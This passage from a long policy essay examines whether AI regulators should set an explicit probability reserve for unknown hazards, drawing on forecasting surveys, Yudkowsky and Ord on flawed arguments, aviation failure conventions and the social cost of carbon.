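In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median probability of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 was 12%, and the superforecasters' was about 2%. In 2026 the experts' median was 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. The two sets of forecasts are only roughly comparable, because those from 2022 did not assume a speed of progress and came from a different panel. Medians for one group also can't show whether the gap between the groups, or the disagreement within them, has narrowed.

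Experts and superforecasters agree fairly well about smaller disasters. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Such an event would resemble past accidents and cyberattacks, so the agreement fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that forecasters do better when they have precedents.

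On other questions, experts still disagree a great deal. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. A regulator who used only the median answer would miss both.

The answers also depend on whom researchers ask and how they phrase the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked a slightly altered version of the 2023 question before a public event, gave a median of about 50%. This was ten times the AI researchers' median, and the paper attributes much of the gap to the kind of people who chose to attend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of significant framing effects in expert surveys.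 In the 2023 survey, for example, some researchers gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment from any future AI advance, while others gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by a failure to control AI, even though the narrower outcome cannot be more probable than the broader one.

The definition of "catastrophic" can also change the estimate. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises a study in which experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The median expert on the Institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. Much of the difference probably comes from the definition, since the underlying paper, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), counts a loss of $100 billion as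 catastrophic. The paper also cautions that its 272 participants were risk specialists with no proven forecasting record, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues.

The language models agree with one another much more than people do, and the newer ones agree most closely. But Kauk thinks they are probably repeating published estimates, and warns that their agreement may give the impression of a consensus that does not exist among humans. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected that human forecasters' estimates might similarly converge on a published median without new evidence. If a regulator published a reserve of 40, later analysts might also settle near 40 because it was the official figure.

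### Which objections apply to a reserve?

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about the probability of extinction, not about reserves. One might try to derive a reserve from such forecasts, because a forecast of AI catastrophe from any cause should include hazards missing from the analysts' list. The experts' 2% and 10%, spread evenly over the years to 2100, come to about 270 and 1,400 in a million per year. Subtracting the invented budget's 60 in a million for known hazards leaves about 210 or 1,340 for everything else.

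Either remainder exceeds the whole budget of 100, so a regulator who believed it would have no room for any known risk. The regulator would be basing a drastic decision on the forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. The surveys also don't show how much of the total their respondents assigned to unlisted hazards. Kauk required each language model to choose the most likely cause from four options, with no option for "something else".

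Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about reference classes is weaker against a reserve than against an extinction forecast. A reserve depends partly on how much analysts usually miss, and rockets and reactors provide a record of that. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the similarity of past cases as a matter of degree, so a regulator could defend a margin ratio as weak inductive evidence. Their objection about theory is stronger, because nobody can model how an undescribed hazard would lead to disaster.

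They also argue that no model can estimate the chance that the model itself is wrong, so a forecaster who allows for that chance, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom recommends, must guess. This is true of a model used alone, but forecasters can also check how often similar models have failed. Benjamin and colleagues did roughly this when they compared the Shuttle's estimated risk with and without the knowledge gained from its accidents. Their ratios may not apply to AI, but they are more than guesses.

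Bias could also run in the opposite direction from the one Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because a developer whose product might fail the test wants the reserve to be small.

Narayanan and Kapoor's principle of legitimacy applies whenever a government makes a reserve binding. It would bar an official from telling developers that unknown hazards carry a risk of 40 in a million when no evidence supports that figure. An official who presented the 40 as a rule instead would have to defend why society should accept the costs of a ceiling at 60. Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer policies that do some good even if the risk turns out to be negligible. A reserve that led developers to improve containment generally might pass that test, but one that kept a useful system off the market might not. The legitimacy argument would not apply to a company that set a reserve voluntarily.

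A reader who commented on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. The reader suggested that policies should help whether the risk is high or negligible. Defenders of a reserve say that leaving the number out sets it at zero, although that reply doesn't support 40 in particular.

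### The knowledge behind the number

Two people can state the same probability on very different grounds. An engineer who gives a pump a 10% chance of failing this year may have records of thousands of similar pumps. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (September 2026) reported a similar figure that rests on a different kind of knowledge, but a reader can't tell that from the percentage.

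Terje Aven, a risk researcher, has argued that analysts should report the strength of their knowledge alongside any probability. He and Roger Flage set out criteria for judging that strength in 2009. Knowledge is strong if the assumptions are very reasonable, analysts have plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree, and people understand the processes involved well enough for their models to predict accurately. It is weak if the analysis depends on major simplifications, reliable data are missing, experts disagree, or people understand the processes poorly.

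By these criteria, a reserve for unknown AI hazards rests on weak knowledge. Its owner has to assume that hazards missed in other technologies are a guide to those missed in AI. The data come mostly from rockets, experts disagree by large factors about the risk of AI catastrophe as a whole, and nobody can understand how an unidentified hazard works. Applying Aven's criteria would let anyone reading the number 40 see this weakness, but the regulator would still need another basis for deciding whether to change the number. Weak knowledge might justify a larger reserve, but the size of the increase would have to be justified separately.

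In *Keep It Complex* (2010), Andy Stirling, a British researcher on science policy, argues more broadly that governments press their advisers for a single definitive answer, and that advisers who comply conceal how far the answer depends on their assumptions. One of his examples is a set of 63 studies of the health and environmental risks of different energy sources. Individual studies gave fairly narrow ranges, but together they supported no clear ranking of the sources. A minister who read only one study would have been too certain of its results. Stirling wants advisers to present several reasonable conclusions and say what each depends on.

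A regulator could follow much of this advice and still set a reserve. Advisers might report that a margin ratio of 1 leads to a ceiling of 50 and a ratio of 4 to a ceiling of 20, and explain the view of AI development behind each ratio. The regulator must eventually choose one ceiling, because a developer either meets the limit or doesn't. Stirling's criticism therefore applies more to advisers who hide the choice in an estimate than to an official who makes it openly.

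In *When (Not) To Use Probabilities* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, objected to invented probabilities. He was responding to an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the world. Physicists had published papers showing that it was safe, but a conference speaker said there was at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the papers contained a serious error, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if they did. Multiplying the two gives at least a one in a million chance of disaster.

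Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg developed this type of reasoning in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If A means that a safety argument is sound and X is the disaster, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose the safety argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. By the speaker's figures, the second term is one in a million, about a thousand times larger than the first. The second term works like a reserve because it covers risk the analysis missed.

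Yudkowsky accepted that the papers might be wrong, but objected that the speaker had made up the two figures and so given them an authority they didn't deserve. He thought people should instead debate directly whether society should ban physics experiments whenever nobody can be completely certain they are safe. More generally, he advised against using a non-numerical process to produce something that looks like a numerical probability.

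The invented reserve of 40 fails this test. A margin ratio does better because engineers derived it partly from counts of failures. Ord and his co-authors similarly tried to estimate how often arguments are flawed from how often journals retract papers. Yudkowsky also conceded that putting a feeling into numbers can help people notice inconsistencies in their beliefs. An analyst might therefore benefit from writing down a private figure for unknown hazards, even if a regulator should not enforce it.

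### Numbers compared with words

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), by Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser, reports experiments in which national security professionals read about proposed actions. Participants who saw the uncertainties as numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more interested in gathering further information, than those who read the same material with the uncertainties in words. The experiments tested an assumption critics often make, that a shaky number will make decision-makers overconfident.

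The results were worse when participants made the estimates themselves. Those who had to give numbers were more overconfident than those who could use words, especially if their judgement was already poor. The authors thought training might correct this. For a reserve, the experiments suggest that a number is more likely to mislead the analysts who produce it than the officials who receive it. That would be a reason to have someone other than the developer's analysts choose the number.

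Vague language also discards information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman and colleagues analysed 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. When they rounded each forecast to the value implied by a standard phrase, such as "likely", the forecasts became consistently less accurate. This loss of accuracy did not depend on extreme probabilities or short time horizons.

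Both teams studied ordinary probabilities, which are thousands of times larger than anything in the invented budget. Precision was useful in the tournament because forecasters could learn from questions that soon had answers. Nobody could get comparable feedback to learn the difference between 4 and 40 in a million. If the true chance were 4 in a million and a forecaster said 40, the error would add only about one billionth of a point to the expected Brier score. The tournament is good evidence against replacing a well-founded number with a phrase, but it can't show that an unfounded number is informative.

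Using words instead of a number doesn't remove the arbitrariness, because each reader may interpret the same words as a different number. The CIA analyst Sherman Kent discovered this after a 1951 report described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), an online experiment with 924 participants, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues measured how often people interpret probability phrases as intended. They used the US intelligence community's official vocabulary, in which "very unlikely" means between 5% and 20%. Participants who saw only the words interpreted them as the official guidelines intended 32% of the time. When the numerical range appeared in brackets next to the phrase, this rose to 66%. Letting participants click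 to open a table of definitions, or hover over the phrase to see them, made little difference.

This vocabulary would be useless for the invented budget, because its lowest category, "almost no chance", covers 1% to 5% and the entire budget is below 1%. Anthropic's risk ratings, such as "very low" and "low", have no numerical definitions.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found similar language in other companies' safety policies. Developers promise to act when a model gives attackers "meaningful" or "significant" help, and they can quietly adjust what those words mean as models improve. Jackson and colleagues want probabilistic thresholds instead, calculated with networks of linked variables that analysts update as evidence arrives. This could improve estimates for known types of attack, but such a network couldn't include a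 hazard that nobody has identified. Still, critics of false precision have to worry about vague wording too, because a company can disguise a change in its standards more easily when they are stated in words than in numbers.

People can also give a number a meaning it was not intended to have. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute presented a result of 23% as the probability that experts gave to rapid AI progress, but the survey had asked participants to predict how other panel members would later judge that progress. After criticism, the Institute corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*. Even when a figure is correctly worded, people can understand it differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a 15% chance of AI catastrophe as optimistic, whereas they would reserve that label for a figure about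 a thousand times lower.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that disclosing uncertainty about ordinary facts and statistics reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when they expressed the uncertainty in words. Their five experiments had 5,780 participants and included one on the BBC News website. People might react differently to a figure with as little support as a reserve, but the results give regulators little excuse for hiding its limitations.

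### Would people treat a reserve as room to spend?

A developer might treat a reserve of 40 in a million as permission to take on that much risk. Budget managers have long complained of a similar problem with money. Edouard Kujawski, Mariana Alvaro and William Edwards (2004) included this problem in a model of project costs under the name "money allocated is money spent". Managers who receive a contingency fund tend to spend it whether or not anything goes wrong, so savings on easy tasks cannot cover overruns on hard ones.

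Suppose two teams each receive 100 for a task and 20 for contingencies. One task turns out to cost 90 and the other 140, so the project needs 230 and has 240. But if the first team finds uses for its full 120, the project will cost 260 and exceed its budget. If the project director had kept the 40 for contingencies in a central fund, the first team would not have had the chance to spend its 20.

Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney (2017) found direct evidence of this kind of spending in US federal agencies, which hold money back during the year in case of unexpected needs and usually lose whatever remains when the year ends. In the last week of the financial year, the agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts as in an average week, and the information technology projects they bought then were of noticeably lower quality. The Justice Department, which could carry over some unspent technology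 money, did not show the same drop in quality.

An annual risk budget could create the same incentive. If no new hazard had appeared by December, a developer might argue that the year's reserve was unused and ask to release a riskier model before the reserve lapsed. A regulator could prevent this by stating that the ceiling on known risk stays in force even if no new hazard appears.

Norway's large public projects suggest that people can leave a reserve alone if somebody else controls it. Since 2000, independent analysts have estimated a range of possible costs for each project. The agency in charge normally receives an amount with a 50% chance of covering the cost, while parliament approves a larger amount, usually with an 85% chance. The ministry holds the difference, and the agency must ask for it. About four in five of the completed projects that researchers followed stayed within the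 larger amount, close to the intended rate. If agencies had routinely treated the whole sum as theirs, many more projects would probably have overrun it.

None of these findings concerns a reserve of probability, which is harder to monitor. The Norwegian ministry can see from its accounts when an agency asks for more money, but a developer can use up a risk reserve without asking anyone, by underestimating a known hazard or adding a new capability whose dangers nobody has examined. Preventing the builder from choosing its own margin, as NASA does, addresses only part of this problem. The body that holds the reserve would also need to check the developer's estimates of known risk and require a new search for hazards whenever the system changed substantially.

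## Does leaving the number out set it at zero?

A regulator who accepts the critics' arguments would still have to deal with hazards nobody has found. Defenders of a reserve say that refusing to choose a number amounts to choosing zero, which is true of some safety rules but not others.

### The argument as a derivation

Let K be the sum of the risks from known hazards, U the risk from unknown ones and T the most risk the regulator will tolerate. Assume for now that analysts have estimated K correctly. The total risk is then very close to K + U. Suppose the regulator approves any system for which

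K ≤ T.

The regulator also wants every approved system to meet the target, K + U ≤ T. A developer may let known risk rise to the limit, so the rule has to work when K = T. The target then becomes T + U ≤ T, which is true only if U is zero, since a probability can't be negative.

In the invented budget, the regulator would have to approve a system with a known risk of 100 in a million, even though the system would exceed the target if unknown hazards added just 1 in a million.

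A regulator can use this rule and still believe that U is large. But if it admits that U may be above zero, it can't promise that every system approved under the rule meets the target.

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, make the same point about spacecraft. An analyst who adds up the listed accident scenarios gets the total risk only in the special case where the list is complete. They propose adding an entry for unknown causes at several levels of the model. If P_T is the total probability of failure and P_K is the part due to known causes, the unknown part is

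P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K).

With a known risk of 10% and a total of 30%, for example, the unknown part is about 22%.

Analysts can't get P_T from the list, so Everett and Dezfuli take it from experience with similar systems. Launch vehicles have historically done no better than about one failure in 200 launches, so an engineer could reasonably doubt that a new design will fail less than once in 500. But Everett and Dezfuli go too far when they add that anyone with no belief about the total has no grounds to suspect that causes are missing. A regulator might suspect that AI developers' lists are incomplete because developers have been surprised before, yet have no idea whether the total is 70 or 700 in a million.

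### A court's version of the argument

The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, accepted an argument of this kind in *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), a dispute over fuel economy. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had set its standard for light trucks by adding fuel-saving technology until the extra cost equalled the extra benefit. It put a monetary value on several uncertain effects, such as congestion, noise and energy security, but considered the benefit of lower carbon emissions too uncertain to value. When the agency argued that it had given this benefit no value, rather than a value of zero, the judges replied, "We fail to see the difference."

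The agency had used a calculation to choose the standard, so a benefit left out of the calculation could not affect the result. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had calculated that a value of $50 per ton of carbon could raise the 2011 targets by 0.4 to 1.1 miles per gallon. The agency's standards rose by only 1.5 miles per gallon between the 2008 and 2011 model years. The court ordered the agency to include a value for carbon.

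Defenders of an AI reserve can use the court's logic but would struggle to get the same order. The petitioners could point to published estimates, and the agency's own lawyer conceded that the range began at $3 per ton. The judges distinguished an earlier case in which they had let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) leave recycling out of a decision about a waste incinerator. In that case, nobody had produced hard evidence that recycling would reduce the incinerator's pollution. Unknown AI hazards are closer to the incinerator case. The defenders' best evidence is probably the margin ratios from spaceflight, and a court might doubt that those apply to AI.

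### Reserves hidden in cautious rules

The derivation fails if analysts deliberately overestimate the known risks. Suppose they use a pessimistic total of 85 for the invented budget, although the best estimate is still 60. If the developer lets all three risks grow in proportion until the pessimistic total reaches 100, the best estimate will be only about 71, leaving a hidden reserve of about 29.

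The derivation also fails if whoever set the limit already lowered it to allow for omissions. Legislators who would tolerate a risk of 140 in a million might set the legal limit at 100 because they expect analysts to miss something. A system with a known risk of 100 would then leave 40 for unknown hazards. A regulator who didn't know this might subtract another 40 from the limit.

| Rule | Highest known risk allowed, on best estimates | Left for unknown hazards |
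|---|---|---|
| Best estimates, limit of 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Best estimates, limit of 100, explicit reserve of 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Pessimistic estimates, limit of 100 | 71 | 29 |
| Best estimates, limit of 100 where legislators would tolerate 140 | 100 | 40 |
| Pessimistic estimates, the same lowered limit, explicit reserve of 40 | 42 | 98 |

A reserve hidden in pessimistic estimates can disappear when those estimates improve. If better research let analysts replace the 85 with 60, the reserve would be gone, even though nobody had learned anything about hazards missing from the list.

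People can also believe in a hidden reserve that isn't there. Chemical regulators often divide a dose that appears harmless to animals by 100 to get a safe dose for people, and some have assumed that this factor is large enough to protect against mixtures of chemicals too. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* finds that the default factors were never intended to represent the worst case, and that the data don't support firm confidence that a factor of 100 is cautious. The same doubt applies to a low limit, because anyone could call it cautious afterwards unless legislators recorded that they had lowered it to allow for omissions.

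An appendix published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes debate over the choice of conservative assumptions as a poor substitute for research that would reduce the uncertainty. Arguing over the size of an explicit reserve could also distract people from such research.

### Rules that don't use a sum

The derivation doesn't apply when no sum decides the outcome. The NRC considers a reactor's calculated risk alongside other evidence, and its guidance on incomplete assessments includes a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action. The European code and the AI companies' frameworks don't add up probabilities, so they don't give unknown hazards a value of zero in this sense.

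Developers can still neglect those hazards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on their commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Nine scored 0%, and the other three scored 10% or less. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sorted safety tests by how well people understood the risks they covered. It placed 170 in the best-understood category and only 2 in the category for entirely unforeseen behaviour. The second result is unsurprising, because it is hard to design a test for something nobody has foreseen. The first is harder to excuse, because a company can commit to searching for new hazards without knowing what it will find.

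The history of polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a family of industrial chemicals, shows how a rule that leaves out a number can have much the same effect as one that sets it at zero. According to *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions*, chemists first made PCBs in 1881 and there was evidence of harm to workers in the 1930s, yet industry used them widely until the late 1970s. Companies could keep using the chemicals until the evidence became overwhelming, without anyone having to assign the harm a probability of zero. After the 1930s, PCBs were an underappreciated hazard rather than an unknown one, but a rule that allows use despite early evidence of harm is unlikely to work better when there is no evidence yet.

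### When the safety argument itself is wrong

So far, the known risks have been correct or deliberately too high. They could also be too low because somebody made a mistake. The formula that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg give in *Probing the Improbable* allows for this. With A again meaning that the safety argument is sound, and X the disaster, it is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

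Anyone who treats the report's figure, P(X | A), as the whole answer assumes either that the argument can't be wrong or that disaster would be no more likely if it were wrong.

Suppose a developer argues that its model gives attackers very little help, and puts the chance of a biological catastrophe at 1 in a million per year. Reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw. If it does, they put the annual chance of catastrophe at 0.2%. Then

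P(X) = (0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.002 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000021,

or 21 in a million, of which the second term contributes 20. Even if the developer refined the calculation until P(X | A) fell to one in a billion, the total would still be about 20.

A second, independent argument would help much more. If it also had a 1% chance of being flawed, both arguments would be flawed in only 1 in 10,000 cases. The second term would drop to 0.2 in a million, provided the chance of catastrophe when both were flawed was still 0.2%.

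Ord and colleagues apply their formula to a safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. The analysis used an argument with about 30 steps, and put the chance of the machine creating a dangerous form of matter that destroyed the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%. To keep the formula's second term below the published figure, the annual chance of disaster given an error would have to be under about 7 in ten million.

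The argument did turn out to have a flaw. After the accelerator had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because nobody would be left to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and concluded the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original estimate. A flaw in a safety argument is therefore a reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove the danger is greater.

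The smaller the reported probability, the more the second term matters. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Almost any reasonable allowance for human error would be far larger than that.

Ord and colleagues give some evidence about how often arguments fail. They cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They also estimate from hospital studies that 1% to 2% of drug doses contain an error. For AI, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a method for expressing confidence in a safety argument as a probability, using as an example the claim that a model cannot give dangerous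 help with cyberattacks. The method could supply a value for P(A).

The other unknown, P(X | not A), is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what it was for the Large Hadron Collider. It is probably no easier to estimate for AI, since Jackson and colleagues find that people dispute both the structure of the catastrophe scenarios and the numbers used in them.

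### Flawed arguments and missing hazards

In 1954 American weapons designers expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model had left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers knew that a nuclear explosion was dangerous, but their argument about the size of this one was flawed.

A hazard missing from an assessment can cause a disaster even if every argument in the assessment is sound. For example, the developer's argument about biological attacks might be flawless, but the model could still cause a kind of catastrophe nobody had considered.

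The formula can account for missing hazards if the argument's conclusion covers every possible cause. For example, an argument that a system's total risk is no more than 60 in a million is unsound if an unlisted hazard adds another 100 in a million. The second term would then include an allowance for unknown hazards, and a regulator who held back a separate reserve would count them twice.

This distinction also affects another objection from Yudkowsky, who had criticised invented probabilities about the Large Hadron Collider. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, he says that once people accept "maybe the analysis could be wrong" as a reason for stopping, no new physics paper can remove that reason, because the new paper might be wrong too. Ord and colleagues answer that independent arguments can make the remaining risk acceptably small, though never zero. That answer is good for flawed arguments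 but weaker for missing hazards, because ten independent arguments about biological attacks would not change the risk from unlisted hazards.

### Alexander's defence of made-up numbers

The formula still needs numbers, and people may have to make some of them up. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends this practice in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013). One of his examples is a standard problem in which doctors estimate the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. The correct answer is 7.8%, but most doctors say about 80%. A doctor who had forgotten how common the disease was could put a guess into Bayes' theorem and get a better answer than intuition gives, as long as the guess was off by less than a factor of ten.

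Alexander sets some conditions, mostly in replies to his readers. People should clearly label made-up numbers as made up, ideally check how much the conclusion changes when the numbers do, and use such numbers only where unaided judgement is likely to be further off. He wants the result to be a second opinion alongside intuition, partly because calculations with tiny probabilities and enormous stakes can lead people to absurd decisions. One reader advised being wary of surprising conclusions that rest on any probability below 1 in 10,000, which is the size of the entire invented budget.

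A regulator would learn more from testing other reserves than from calling a reserve of 40 made up. With a known risk of 60 and a limit of 100, the system passes with a reserve of 4 and fails with a reserve of 50, so a regulator who considers both figures plausible can't rely on either. But the system fails under every margin ratio for a new system, so a regulator who accepts those ratios doesn't need to know which one is right.

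It is harder to show that unaided judgement would do worse, because unknown hazards have no known answer to check it against. The mammogram problem has one, so we can see how bad the doctors' intuition is. The doctor also combines the guess with a measured fact, the accuracy of the test. A regulator only subtracts the reserve from the limit, so an error of 30 in the reserve becomes an error of 30 in the ceiling.

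*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) offers a different defence, that nobody can avoid rough and disputed probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. The engineers who warned against launching Challenger had no large statistical trials to draw on either. This is a good reply to anyone who wants precise figures before acting on AI risk. However, a regulator can act without choosing a probability, for example by requiring stronger containment for every model above a certain capability level.

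### Does any explicit number beat zero?

An explicit reserve can be worse than none, even if closeness to the truth is all that matters. A positive reserve is more accurate than zero only if it is less than twice the true risk from unknown hazards. If that risk is 4 in a million, a reserve of 40 in a million is off by 36, while a reserve of zero is off by only 4.

A reserve can also be too small to matter. If the regulator held back 1% of the invented budget, the ceiling on known risk would fall from 100 to 99. The system at 60 would still pass, and so would one at 98. The regulator would also imply that analysts had already found 99% of the risk.

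Such a token reserve could do harm if people took it as proof that somebody had dealt with unknown hazards. A company might cut the team that searches for them, and a regulator might stop asking about the search because the budget already included a reserve. Leaving the reserve out would then have been safer, since the gap might have prompted questions.

A very large reserve has the opposite problem. Suppose the regulator held back 90 in a million, so that the ceiling on known risk was 10. A careful developer with a known risk of 60 might be unable to comply and have to withdraw a useful system. If its customers moved to a less careful company outside the regulator's reach, with a known risk of 90, the public could end up in more danger. Total risk would rise from 120 to 180 if each company's unknown risk equaled its known risk. With no reserve, the careful developer would have kept its customers.

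This outcome might be avoided if the customers do without the product or the regulator can keep the other company out of the market. But a defender can't assume that a larger reserve always makes people safer, even if the unknown risk is large.

### A figure that people can dispute

A more modest claim, which is easier to defend, is that if a regulator publishes a figure and the reasons for it, other people can challenge it and the regulator can revise it. The US government's "social cost of carbon", an estimate of the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, shows how this can work. According to *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases (Carbon Dioxide, Methane, Nitrous Oxide)* (2017), a timeline that Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP) has kept up to date, a group of federal agencies calculated the first common figure in 2010. By 2016 it was $36 a ton.

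The first Trump administration withdrew the group's estimates in 2017. Agencies then left out harm to other countries and gave less weight to future harm, which cut their figures to about a seventh of what they had been. The Biden administration restored the earlier approach in 2021, with a figure of $51 after adjusting for inflation. In 2023 the EPA published an estimate of $190, after updating the method and giving future harm more weight.

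Because the assumptions were public, people could argue about whether an American agency should count damage abroad, or how much a loss in 2100 should matter today. Outside researchers published a rival estimate of $185 in 2022. The debate didn't produce agreement, and the low figures used after 2017 show that an agency can count a harm and still give it very little weight. But critics could see what had changed and by how much.

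Publishing the figure also made it easy to attack. In May 2025, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies not to put a monetary value on greenhouse gas emissions even where court rulings require them to measure the effects. He wrote in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) that the uncertainties were too great and that the figures "would simply mislead the American public". Critics of a numerical reserve for AI make much the same argument. But if an agency still decides by adding up costs and benefits, leaving carbon out repeats the approach that the Ninth Circuit rejected. Clark also argued that agencies should consider only what the law requires, but that is a separate question about their authority.

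A right to challenge the figure matters as much as publication. Two groups of states sued over the Biden administration's interim estimates, and appeals courts dismissed both cases because the states couldn't show that the estimates had injured them. A regulator that wanted outsiders to test its AI reserve would therefore need to say who could contest the figure and when the figure would be reviewed. The regulator could publish a reserve of zero, but it would then have to explain why it believed the list of hazards was complete.

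## Have allowances set by convention worked in other fields?

A regulator that published a reserve for unknown hazards and promised to review it would need a way to learn whether the number was too large or too small. Aviation authorities, toxicologists, American water regulators and European insurers have all faced a similar problem with allowances whose sizes were first set largely by convention. These allowances are not strictly reserves, because they mostly cover uncertainty about hazards already identified. But they show what can happen when people adopt a number before they have evidence for it.

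### One hundred ways to lose an airliner

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits the probability of each failure that could destroy an airliner to one in a billion per flight-hour. It traces this limit to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight-hours and that failures of aircraft systems caused about 10% of them. They concluded that system failures in a new design should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million flight-hours.

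To check a design against that total, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the results. According to FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the officials considered this onerous and somewhat impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the total:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour.

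The first two figures had some basis in accident records, but European regulators admitted that the third, the count of about 100, did not. The Joint Aviation Authorities' version of the guidance, *System Design and Analysis*, describes that count as "assumed, arbitrarily".

The assumption can accidentally create a reserve. Suppose engineers find 60 catastrophic failure conditions in a new airliner, and each just meets its limit. They use 60 of the 100 shares, leaving 40 for undiscovered conditions. If the engineers find 140, the known conditions alone exceed the total by 40%. This excess can go unnoticed because the convention was meant to avoid adding the conditions up.

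The FAA's guidance for small aircraft, *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), deals with this problem better. It assumes about ten catastrophic conditions, a figure it attributes to past service history, and suggests stricter limits for aircraft with considerably more. It also starts from a much higher accident rate, so for the lightest single-engine aircraft the same calculation gives a limit of one in a million per flight-hour, a thousand times looser than the airliner limit.

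Engineers still argue about the airliner figure. In a mailing-list discussion called *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, one participant called it a legacy number that might be 10 to 100 times too permissive, because modern fleets are larger, fly more and may carry more equipment that can fail catastrophically. Another replied that it came from about three decades of post-war experience, and cited *Systematic Safety*, a 1982 book by Lloyd and Tye that also assumed as many as 100 catastrophic effects.

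The safety record of airliners seems to vindicate the convention. John Downer, who studies technological risk at the University of Bristol, infers from the accident rate that their critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours (*What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, The MIT Press Reader). The FAA says it has kept the Concorde values because airliners are still acceptably safe in service.

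However, the FAA gives much of the credit to fail-safe design, in which no single failure, however improbable, should be able to cause a catastrophe. It adds that the numbers aren't goals for the accident rate, and that meeting them isn't enough if experience suggests a failure can happen. The record is therefore evidence that the whole system of design, inspection and regulation works, but very weak evidence that 100 was the right count. If the British officials had assumed 50 or 200, the limit on each failure would have been twice or half as high, and the accident record probably couldn't show which figure was best.

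Downer goes further and argues that calculations of a new airframe's reliability cannot work in principle. He thinks they work in practice because of methods highly specific to aviation, so their success there is no reason to trust similar calculations for nuclear reactors. The same warning seems to apply to AI.

### What changed after an accident

In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with a contaminated control valve that nobody had detected. During the flight, the contamination and a short circuit together caused a thrust reverser to deploy, and 223 people died. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022) cites the crash as an example of a "latent" failure, one that stays hidden until a second failure makes it dangerous. The rules at the time did not prevent an aircraft from flying in that condition.

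Regulators took a long time to agree on a general solution. The FAA (2006) asked a working group of industry and government experts to standardise how such risks are treated. The group's 2010 report recorded seven dissenting opinions on latent failures. The FAA amended its main rule in August 2024, 33 years after the 1991 crash.

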